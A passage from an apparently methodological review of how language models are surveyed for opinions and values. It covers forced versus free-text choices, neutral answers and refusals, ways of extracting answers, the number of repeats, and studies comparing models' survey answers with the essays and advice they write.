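| Country | Listed options | Free text, "take a clear stance" | Free text, "feel free to express yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 69 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when their responses are not forced. These averages clearly support that conclusion only for the United States. For Germany, free-text responses gave both the best and the worst match.

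The researchers also counted which of four formats, including one with the options reversed, scored best for each model and country. In the scores behind the table, a free-text format won in 10 of 15 cases. But two of the four formats used free text, so by chance one of them would win about half the time, and they would win ten or more cases in roughly 15% of such experiments. The Bengali results can't settle whether free text does better, because three of the four columns for Bangladesh repeat figures from the English results.

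Removing the options also changed the questions. For example, instead of rating from 1 to 10 how justifiable abortion is, models responded to the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable", and GPT-4o then converted the reply back into a number. A model that would have given a moderate rating could easily object to the word "always" instead. This makes it hard to separate the effect of removing the options from the effects of the new wording and the conversion.

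### Choosing between values

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, changed the options more directly. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked the models in general terms which of two values should take priority, and also gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, each supported by different values. They call the general answers stated preferences and the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, although both are replies to hypothetical questions.

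Each part had a forced version with two options and an expanded version that added "equal" and "it depends / I cannot decide". In the expanded version, neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of a model's stated preferences.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a ranking of the 16 values. They based the stated ranking on how often each value won its comparisons, and the revealed ranking on Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players from wins and losses. They left neutral answers out of both. To compare the rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation, which for 16 values without ties is

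ρ = 1 − Σd²/680,

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

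By the formula, a correlation of 0.2 means a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, and 0.7 means they differ by between three and four places.

A hypothetical example shows why the correlation can rise when models are allowed to answer the general questions neutrally. Suppose a model firmly prioritizes truthfulness over creativity but has no priority between creativity and adaptability. If it has to choose between the last two, its choice may depend on the wording or the order of the options, yet that choice counts as much as the firm one. Many such choices make the ranking noisy. With a neutral option, the model can answer "equal" for creativity and adaptability, so the ranking is based on the comparisons where it has a preference. The forced dilemmas still provide thousands of choices to compare with that ranking.

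Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well removes most of those choices. If a model answers neutrally 98% of the time, only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas remain, and one or two decisions can move a value several places in the ranking. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero. The Mistral models with 8 billion parameters answered nearly every dilemma neutrally, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. With so few choices, a correlation near zero is poor evidence that a model's choices contradict its stated values.

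The share of neutral answers is also hard to interpret. A model that picked at random from the four options would answer neutrally half the time, which is close to the lowest neutral rate for stated preferences. The researchers asked about each pair of values in both orders, but always listed the neutral options third and fourth. A model that tended to pick the last option would therefore tend to answer "it depends" whatever the values were. Qwen 3 8B mostly gave that answer, and it's impossible to tell from this design how much of that was due to the option's position.

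The wording of the questions may also explain part of the rise from 0.2 to 0.7, if it changed along with the options. For the forced condition, the researchers reproduced an earlier protocol, which included questions such as which value is "more important to uphold". The templates for the expanded version asked what should take priority when two values conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

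Still, Llama's choices in the dilemmas matched the preferences it volunteered well enough to be evidence that forced choices aren't just noise. But putting a model's stated ranking into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it, rarely brought its choices closer to that ranking and often moved them further away.

### Neutral answers and partisan verdicts

A model can also answer a question neutrally and then favour one side when it judges other answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this in five models with about 900 questions that people disagree about, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Where the researchers knew how people had answered, they kept only questions where no answer had more than about 70% support.

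Each model took several roles. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a pairwise judge, it read one short argument for each side and picked the better one or declared a tie. As a pointwise judge, it scored each argument from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

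On controversial questions, the share of neutral outcomes was 79 to 96 percentage points lower for pairwise judges than for answerers, 46 to 68 points lower for pointwise judges, and 35 to 75 points lower after debates. Results were less uniform on other topics. For example, on puzzles about which of two explanations fits a short story, four of the five models were more neutral as pointwise judges than as answerers.

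Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training has given models only a facade of neutrality. Their results fit that explanation, but the prompts asked the models to judge qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, which is different from asking for their own view. Someone with no view on social circles can still find one argument better written. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral, which suggests that it had been responding largely to the quality of the arguments.

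The debates suggest the same thing. The share of ties depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models argued. Radharapu and colleagues see this as a sign that each judge keeps to its own stance. But the share of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates, so the judges may only differ in how readily they call a tie.

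The neutral answers also depended on the format. In early trials that didn't mention a neutral answer, GPT-4o often picked a side. The researchers then explicitly offered a neutral answer in every role, so these experiments don't show that models volunteer neutral answers. In the Political Compass study, by contrast, models given only four partisan options often declined to choose any of them. The studies used different models, questions and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

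### Whether forcing weakens or strengthens measured values

*GYROval*, the 2026 benchmark of cultural values, describes the effect of forced choice as disputed. It cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as evidence that forcing a choice makes values look weaker than they are, and Kabir and colleagues as evidence that it makes them look stronger. Neither study tested this effect directly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found near-random answers after correcting for order and labels, but they had no free-text condition, so they can't tell whether forcing a choice weakened the values that models expressed. Kabir and colleagues compared forced and free answers, but they measured how closely each matched the answers of people in a given country. A match can become closer because the model expresses a weaker value. For example, if people in a country rate the importance of God at 5 out of 10,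 a model that moves from 9 to 5 matches them better.

The small test by Wang and colleagues is more relevant, because most of GPT-4's free replies had no lean while its forced answers did. This fits the idea that forcing a choice makes values look stronger, at least for one old model. But near-random forced choices can hide a value that the model would express in an essay. Forcing could therefore have opposite effects on different models, or on different questions for the same model.

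*GYROval* presents 224 short scenarios, forces a choice between two defensible options in each, and scores a model by how often it picks the option on one side of a value. Across 20 models, the order of the scores stayed fairly stable when the topic changed or when the scenario gave the model a different role, such as adviser or judge. For the 11 models tested further, the order also held up in Russian and at another temperature. However, the scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale. This suggests forced answers may be better for comparing models than for measuring how strongly one model leans.

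Even the comparison has a weakness, because the options always appeared in the same order. An audit could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them it was the second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high under every condition, which would make its place in the ranking look stable. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the researchers didn't record how large the study was or which models it covered.

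### When forcing exposes a lean and when it creates one

Forced choice remains common. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which studies what states of the world models prefer, tells models to respond with only "A" or "B". Researchers force a choice mainly because neutral wording can hide which way a model leans. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), the model Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in 88% of its replies to hypothetical public-policy questions. When it had to pick a side, its positions had an average strength of 3.03, not far below the 3.37 of Grok 4.6, which failed to reach a verdict only 3% of the time. A poll that accepted neutral answers would have made the two models look very different, even though both take strong positions when pressed.

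But a model can take a strong position when forced to choose without that position affecting its replies to users. In the same test, Muse Glimmer's own views had almost no measurable influence on its replies.

The main argument against forcing is that it can turn a negligible difference into a firm answer. Suppose a model gives "it depends" a probability of 0.97, "yes" 0.02 and "no" 0.01. If the pollster removes the neutral option and the other two keep their proportions, the probability of "yes" becomes

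0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 0.67.

Suppose a model almost always answers neutrally when it can, but is more likely to answer "yes" than "no". If it is forced to choose between them at a temperature of zero, it will answer "yes" on every repeat. With a real model, the instruction to choose may also change the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", because it changes the prompt.

Repeating the forced question with the options reversed, and with several wordings and instructions, helps distinguish these cases. If the model picks the same side throughout, it probably leans that way, though perhaps only slightly. If its choice changes with the order or wording, the format is producing the preference. A forced answer alone can't show how strong a lean is. Comparing it with how often the model takes that side when it can give a neutral answer is useful for this.

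In the American survey about the courts, offering "don't know" as an option hardly changed the balance among people who took a side, but models may not behave the same way.

### "It depends", a midpoint and a refusal

"It depends" can be a complete answer to an underspecified question. If the model takes a side once the pollster supplies the missing facts, its answer depended on them. If it still says "it depends", it may be following a habit from training. *Mind the Gap* combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide" in its expanded options, so they don't separate a conditional answer from indecision.

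Dropping these answers makes a view look more general than it is, because the remaining answers come from times when the model assumed facts that may not match the user's situation.

Someone who rates the importance of religion at 3 out of 5 may think it is moderately important, and an answer of "equal" can be a real judgement that neither of two values should take priority. But a model may also choose the midpoint to avoid the question. Dropping midpoints leaves only the more extreme answers. If five answers on a five-point scale are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, their average is 3.6, but it rises to 4.5 without the midpoints.

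Coding refusals as midpoints makes a model that declined to answer look moderate. Leaving them out is safe only if they are unrelated to the answers the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on 50 questions and "no" on 50, but answers 80% of the first group and only 20% of the second because its training discourages "no" answers. It then gives 40 "yes" answers and 10 "no" answers, so leaving out the refusals makes it appear to favour "yes" by four to one when it is evenly divided.

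Missing answers do cluster in practice. In the experiment by Kabir and colleagues, between 5% and 7% of free-text replies for Germany and the United States did not fit any point on the scale, mostly on questions about abortion and the importance of God. Every reply for Bangladesh fit. Dropping the replies that did not fit would remove some of the most contested answers, but only for Germany and the United States.

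Researchers have handled refusals in different ways. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that Santurkar and colleagues excluded the refusal option, and that another survey gave each action a probability of one half when a model produced no valid answer. Wang and colleagues also coded unclear replies as 0.5, which had little effect because there were few of them. When many replies are unclear, this coding can hide a clear pattern. If a model gives no verdict 88% of the time and says "yes" the other 12% of the time, it scores 0.56, which looks like a nearly even split.

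The effect of these choices is easy to see in an invented poll with 30 "yes" answers, 10 "no" answers, 40 neutral answers and 20 refusals:

| How the pollster counts | Result for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Share of all replies | 30% |
| Neutral answers and refusals both count as half | 60% |
| Neutral answers count as half, refusals left out | 62.5% |
| Neutral answers and refusals both left out | 75% |

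If the pollster had forced a choice and the 40 replies that took a side had stayed the same, the result could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how the other 60 replies split.

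## Experiments on extracting and repeating answers

A poll's result also depends on the extraction method, which is how the pollster turns a model's output into a recorded answer. Different methods can give different results for the same model and question, and repeating the question more often doesn't remove the difference.

### Six methods applied to one question

Suppose a pollster asks a model whether cities should ban private cars from their centres and offers the options "A. Yes", "B. No" and "C. It depends on the city". The table shows invented results for one model.

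| Extraction method | "Yes" | "No" | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer token | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One deterministic answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 sampled answers | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 100 answers after written reasoning | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Distribution the model states itself | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 100 free-text replies sorted by a classifier | 20% | 5% | 75% |

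For the first-token method, the pollster looks up the probabilities that the reply starts with "A", "B" or "C" and rescales them to add up to 100%. In this example they were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, which gives "A" 60%. The other 0.90 went to words that open a full sentence, such as "Whether", so the 60% describes only the one reply in ten that starts with a letter. When a model replies with a bare letter, the method saves the pollster from repeating the question, because the probabilities approximate how often each letter would come up. But some providers hide the probabilities or show only the most likely few, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out.

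Running a model once at a temperature of zero gives a deterministic answer. At that setting, this model's answer starts with "Whether" and ends with "It depends on the city", which doesn't show that half of its sampled answers take a side. Some models don't allow this method, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which has no temperature setting according to *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026).

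Repeated sampling means asking the question many times at an ordinary temperature and counting the answers. The counts show how often someone asking the same way would get each answer, but they vary by chance, and collecting them takes more compute.

A pollster can also tell the model to reason in writing, and then record only its final answer. In the example, the model often brings up deliveries and disabled residents and then answers "No". Its answer can depend on which considerations happened to come up in that run.

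For a self-stated distribution, the model gives a percentage for each option in a single reply. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes such percentages as "numeric reports from a language model". A reply of "45% yes" could be a prediction of how people would answer, a guess about the model's own answers or a degree of certainty. It need not match how often the model answers "yes" when it has to choose.

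Free text lets a model give an answer that the pollster didn't list, and a classifier then sorts the replies. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that simulations of human opinion should use free text more often. Only 4 of the 53 studies they reviewed relied mainly on it. But some replies fit more than one category. A reply that supports a ban with exemptions for residents could count as "Yes" or as "It depends", so the 75% in the table partly reflects the classifier's rules.

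Depending on the method, the pollster could report that this model supports the ban, opposes it or thinks it depends on the city.

### First tokens and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a chat model's most likely first letter differs from the answer in its written reply. They tested six models on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten option orders. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

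Refusals caused many of the mismatches, because a model can decline in writing even when its most likely letter stands for a substantive option. Llama 2 7B refused about half the questions. Telling models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it. Showing them an example of the format often increased the mismatch. The example ended in "Answer: C", and the first-token method then recorded C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

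Results based on written answers depend on how accurately those answers are classified. Simple text matching agreed with human labels on 55% of the replies. A small Mistral model agreed on 35% without examples, 96% after training on 80 labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000. For a model like Llama 2 70B, a poor classification method could therefore cause more errors than reading the first token.

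A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The two methods were about equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first-token answers matched its written ones.

These models are old, and few re-tests have used current ones. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) used both methods to measure how edits affected a model's choices. The methods agreed on the direction of the effect in all six comparisons of content but disagreed in four of the six comparisons of location. So the choice of method can still change a conclusion, though this experiment doesn't show how often the two methods would give different answers in an opinion survey.

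### Eight methods for closed-ended answers

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of extraction methods. The researchers generated 32 million responses with eight methods, using ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Each prompt described a real participant in one of four American or German political surveys, and the model predicted that person's answer rather than giving its own. The researchers then compared the prediction with the participant's actual answer.

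The methods based on token probabilities did worst overall. Restricting the model's output to valid options gave the best predictions of individuals on most surveys. Having the model state a distribution over the options gave the best match for groups, such as the residents of one state. Written reasoning didn't consistently help, even in the two Qwen 3 models with built-in reasoning.

Ahnert and colleagues caution that nobody has shown their results apply to other uses. In a poll of models answering for themselves, there is no human answer to predict, so the accuracy results don't carry over. The robustness results are more relevant because they don't require a correct answer. The researchers reversed the options and replaced their full text with letters, then measured how well a model's answers agreed across the versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest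 models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when restricted to valid options, and 0.76 with classified free text.

That ranking probably also holds for polls in which a model answers for itself, since a model's tendency to pick A doesn't depend on whom it is imitating. The scores may be lower in those polls, though, because the model has no profile, such as "a strong Republican", that would lead it to name the same candidate every time.

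### Percentages that a model states itself

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that models stated for each answer option on the World Values Survey with their token probabilities. Without a persona, the option with the highest stated percentage was also the model's most likely letter on only 56% to 68% of questions, depending on the model. The stated distributions were also much flatter, with entropy (a measure of spread) averaging between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities and 0.77 for people's answers.

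Liu and colleagues interpret the token probabilities as the model's behaviour and the stated percentages as its knowledge of a group's opinions. Treating the token probabilities as behaviour assumes that the model replies with the most likely letter, which the older chat models in the mismatch study often didn't do. Treating the percentages as knowledge of a group's opinions makes sense when the prompt names a country, but when it names no group, it is unclear whose opinions the percentages describe.

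A flat distribution can also resemble a population's answers by accident. Among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match to the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1 32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options.

### Libovický's study of the World Values Survey

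*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested how reasoning and sampling affect the apparent similarity between models and people. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. In one version they gave only a number, and in the other they first justified their answer step by step. Libovický ran both versions deterministically and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, then compared the answers with those of people in six countries.

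The table shows the distance from American answers. To calculate it, Libovický put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, squared the differences from the American averages and averaged the squares over the questions.

| Model | Direct, deterministic | Direct, sampled | Reasoned, deterministic | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
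| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral's answers therefore look about as close to Americans' answers as those of another Western country. With reasoning and a deterministic answer, the distance between Mistral and the United States is more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran.

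Sampling brought the answers closer in all eight comparisons. Reasoning brought sampled answers closer for three models but moved EuroLLM's further away. Some of the benefit of sampling may come from averaging itself, because a single answer has to be a whole number on the scale, while an average of many answers can fall between whole numbers, as a population's average does.

Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots. For a poll of models' own answers, this is a better reason than the closer match with Americans' answers, because resembling Americans' answers doesn't make a model's answer a more accurate account of its own position.

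The similarity metric can also change the conclusion. The squared difference compares averages, while another common metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares whole distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, while a model answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Both averages are 5.5, so the squared difference is zero even though the model and the population have no answers in common.

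The metrics conflicted in this way for Llama 3 when it answered directly, as sampling lowered its squared difference from Americans but raised its divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. The correlation between the two metrics was 0.465 across all models, languages and countries, but it was 0.832 for Mistral and 0.276 for Llama 3. The correlation between their rankings was higher, at 0.717 overall, so the metrics agree better on which results are closer than on how much closer.

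Libovický also measured whether the same answers tend to go together in models as in people. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. On this measure, the distance between models and human populations ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1, while human populations were at most 0.95 apart. Mistral's best match on average answers had a distance of 1.62 because its answers were too strongly linked. However, each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and seeing its earlier answers may have strengthened the links. Asking each question in a separate session would avoid this.

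Most earlier studies sampled between 1 and 10 answers. Libovický recommends dozens in the abstract and at least 100 in the conclusion. The squared difference became stable at about 100 answers. The divergence became stable only after several hundred, probably because it depends on the share of every option and not just on the average.

### Whether reasoning makes opinions more consistent or neutral

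Kour and colleagues compared the answers models gave directly, after reasoning, and after also reviewing that reasoning. They found no general move towards neutrality. On their scale of stance strength, reasoning raised the scores of six models and lowered those of four. GPT-4o went from 0.45 to 0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.79 to 0.69. Reasoning also narrowed the range of scores across models from 0.36–0.79 to 0.44–0.69.

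Reasoning alone barely changed how consistent most models were across related questions. After the review step, nine of the ten models scored between 0.01 and 0.11 higher on consistency than when they answered directly. Milder answers may explain some of this gain, because the score also rises when answers move towards the midpoint. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the largest gains, and the strength of its stances fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

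The models in that study were instructed to reason, but many newer models have built-in reasoning that users can turn on or off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five such models 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and three times with more reasoning. The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since verdicts also varied between repeats in the same mode on up to 7 scenarios. The ethical theory a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios.

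The five models agreed about as much without reasoning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78) as with it (0.79). On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more, because some increase was likely by chance on scenarios selected for disagreement, and the models stopped being unanimous on four of the other 79. The models also reasoned for very different lengths, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

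Reasoning helps more clearly when a model would otherwise favor one letter regardless of the option it labels. Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas to nine models in Korean, with 40 repeats split evenly between two option orders. Through Anthropic's command-line tool, Claude Opus 4.8 mostly chose the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas, so the option it chose most often changed with the order. That share fell to 39% through the programming interface without reasoning, and to 22% with reasoning enabled. Choosing at random with equal odds would produce this pattern on about 34% of dilemmas, so the 22% is no evidence that the model favored a letter. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share fell from 100% to 22% when the researchers switched to its own interface and enabled reasoning.

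A model may not reason even when reasoning is enabled. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. In a later session with translations of the same dilemmas, it reasoned on 150 of 717 prompts in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. Two pollsters who both report "reasoning on" may therefore be describing quite different conditions. In English, Claude Opus 5's choices were already firm at the lowest setting, where it never reasoned. A higher setting made it reason more often but left its choices about as firm.

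How researchers accessed Opus 4.8 also affected whether it refused. Won and colleagues recorded refusals on 74 of 720 prompts through the programming interface and none through the command-line tool. In another test, adding a system prompt written for an AI agent reduced refusals from 85 to zero. Someone who used only the command-line tool would have missed the model's objections to the format.

Other results suggest that reasoning can move opinions in a particular direction. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), reasoning changed the value profiles of four models, generally giving more weight to self-enhancement and conservation, though the direction depended on whether a model had undergone alignment training. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that Qwen models' positions on the Political Compass Test were generally closer together with reasoning on. The study compares two complete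 procedures, so its results don't show that reasoning alone caused the difference. Positions that are close together also aren't necessarily neutral, because a model can take the same partisan position every time.

Results were similarly mixed when Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason their way to answers that fit a given political profile (*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*). The fit improved, but some bias remained.

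### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p each time, and the repeats are independent. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of k answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The standard error of the share of "yes" answers is the square root of this:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/k).

If a model answers "yes" with probability p = 0.5, the standard error of its share of "yes" answers is 0.16 for 10 repeats and 0.05 for 100. Such a model will usually answer "yes" between 20% and 80% of the time in a poll with 10 repeats, and between 40% and 60% of the time in one with 100. Halving the standard error requires four times as many repeats.

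The formula is misleading when every answer is the same. If a model answers "yes" ten times out of ten, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model that says "yes" only 74% of the time would produce ten in a row in about one poll in 20. Even 100 "yes" answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 97%.

Repeating a prompt reduces only the error from variation between runs of that prompt. If a model says "yes" 70% of the time when the question mentions "banning cars" and 40% of the time when it mentions "car-free streets", 10,000 repeats of the first wording would measure the 70% precisely but wouldn't reveal the 30-point gap.

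Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't show how other models would answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models state how likely a described traveller was to fly to each of 300 airports, up to 20 times per prompt. Each model's top choices settled after a few repeats. But Llama models of different sizes had the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, and switching between these models changed the distribution more than changing the prompt for a single model did.

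### What 60 "yes" answers in 100 runs mean

If a model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 runs, the best estimate is that it answers "yes" about 60% of the time to that prompt under those settings. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether "yes" is even the more likely answer. A model equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" would give at least 60 of either answer in about 6% of such sets of 100 runs.

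The 60% doesn't measure the model's confidence. A model could express complete certainty in all 100 replies and still change sides between them, or it could say "yes" every time while adding that the arguments are almost evenly balanced. The figure also depends on the temperature setting, so a pollster could raise it without changing the model.

The result also doesn't mean that 60% of any population would say "yes", because all 100 answers come from one model. If surveys of a population also find 60% support, the match might be a coincidence and could disappear at a different temperature. To predict public opinion, a pollster has to compare the model's answers with those of real people on many questions. Running the model another thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of how often it says "yes".

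## Comparisons of survey answers with what models write and advise

People ask chatbots for essays, speeches or help with decisions, but few ask them to rate a policy from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". To find out whether survey answers predict what a model writes or advises, researchers need both from the same model on the same questions. Many studies collect only the writing or advice, so their results can be compared only loosely with surveys.

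### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write in Swedish about 107 political issues, such as adopting the euro or increasing wolf hunting. The study took place in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, and most of the issues came from online voter guides, which compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. The researchers combined every issue with 77 writing tasks, including opinion pieces, speeches, policy briefs and LinkedIn posts.

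The tasks come from IssueBench, a benchmark with 3,916 writing templates taken from real requests to chatbots. Paul Röttger led both IssueBench and the Political Compass study, and co-authored the Swedish study. Bruinsma and colleagues translated 77 of the templates and kept the benchmark's neutral, positive ("is a good idea") and negative ("is a bad idea") framings. That made 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero, and 146,350 of the replies contained text.

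Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies into six categories: only supportive, mostly supportive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly opposed, only opposed, and refusal. Refusals made up 0.9% of the replies, and DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 2.9%. The table counts the issues on which at least half of a model's replies to neutral prompts fell into one category. Neither opposing texts nor refusals reached half on any issue.

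| Model | Only supportive | Mostly supportive | Neutral | No category reached half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

The researchers then scored each text from +2 (only supportive) to −2 (only opposed), left out the refusals, and averaged the scores for each model and issue. For example, on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 supportive texts, 25 neutral ones and 37 opposing ones, and refused three times. Its average was −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from the rest on migration and crime. Its texts mostly supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other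 models averaged almost zero.

The voter guides record each party's position on a similar scale, without a midpoint. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points out of a possible 4. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. The differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports these results.

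### How a model can land in the middle

GPT and DeepSeek both looked moderate on average. GPT did mostly because it wrote balanced texts, but DeepSeek wrote few of those. On 38 issues, at least half of DeepSeek's texts gave only supporting arguments. The propositions came from both left and right, so supporting them didn't put DeepSeek close to any one party. Someone who asks it for a single text could easily get a one-sided one.

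The distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. Suppose a model writes balanced texts and scores 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party is then 1 on issues where the party answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 where it answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". The nearest party is the one that used the strong answers least often, regardless of which side it took. This could explain part of the Social Democrats' lead, especially for GPT.

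A bigger problem is that the neutral prompts may not have been neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. This would help explain why no model mostly opposed any proposition. It would also explain why the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which point in opposite political directions. Agreeing with both would look confused in a survey respondent, but a model could argue for both simply by following the instructions.

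Questionnaires tend to make models look less centrist, because each answer puts the model on one side and no balanced essays pull the average towards zero. A Danish team had models from several of the same families take positions on statements from candidate tests, which resemble the Swedish voter guides. Its conclusion is the title of the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). The Danish and Swedish results are compatible, since the countries, tasks and scoring differ. But the Swedish researchers didn't give their six models the questionnaire, so nobody knows how well the models' answers would have predicted their texts.

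Writing tasks don't always place models in the political center either. In the American version of the study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that this is because Swedish politics is further left than American politics. Another possible reason is that the American comparison had only two parties, neither of them in the middle.

The length limit may also have affected the classification. Replies could run to about 1,000 tokens, and the researchers kept texts that were cut off at that point. An essay that argued for the euro first and ran out of space before the case against it would count as only supportive. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two people to classify by hand, which could reveal such errors, but that check is unfinished.

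### Following a forced choice into advice

*Advising or Convincing?*, published in November 2026, directly tests the link between survey answers and advice. It covers 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. The researchers first had six models choose between two opposing answers to each question six times, varying the order. They counted the side a model chose more often as its position, and excluded the 13 cases in which its choices split evenly.

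The researchers then put the same questions in three other ways, using new conversations. In the advocacy condition, the user asked for the best argument for a given side. In the hypothetical condition, the user said they had been asked the question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice condition, the user leaned towards one side of a decision they had to make themselves, such as whether to stand up as soon as a plane has landed. Each condition covered both sides of every question.

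Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how strongly each reply supported either side, up to a maximum of 4. Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's own side, and b the score when the user leans the other way, with positive numbers always favouring the model's side. The two measures are

own influence = (a + b)/2

ask influence = (a − b)/2.

Grok 4.6, for example, chose the side against cancelling student debt on a large scale. Its replies scored +4 whichever way the user leaned, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. A model that fully backed the user's view would score +4 when the user leaned one way and −4 when the user leaned the other, so its own influence would be 0 and its ask influence would be 4.

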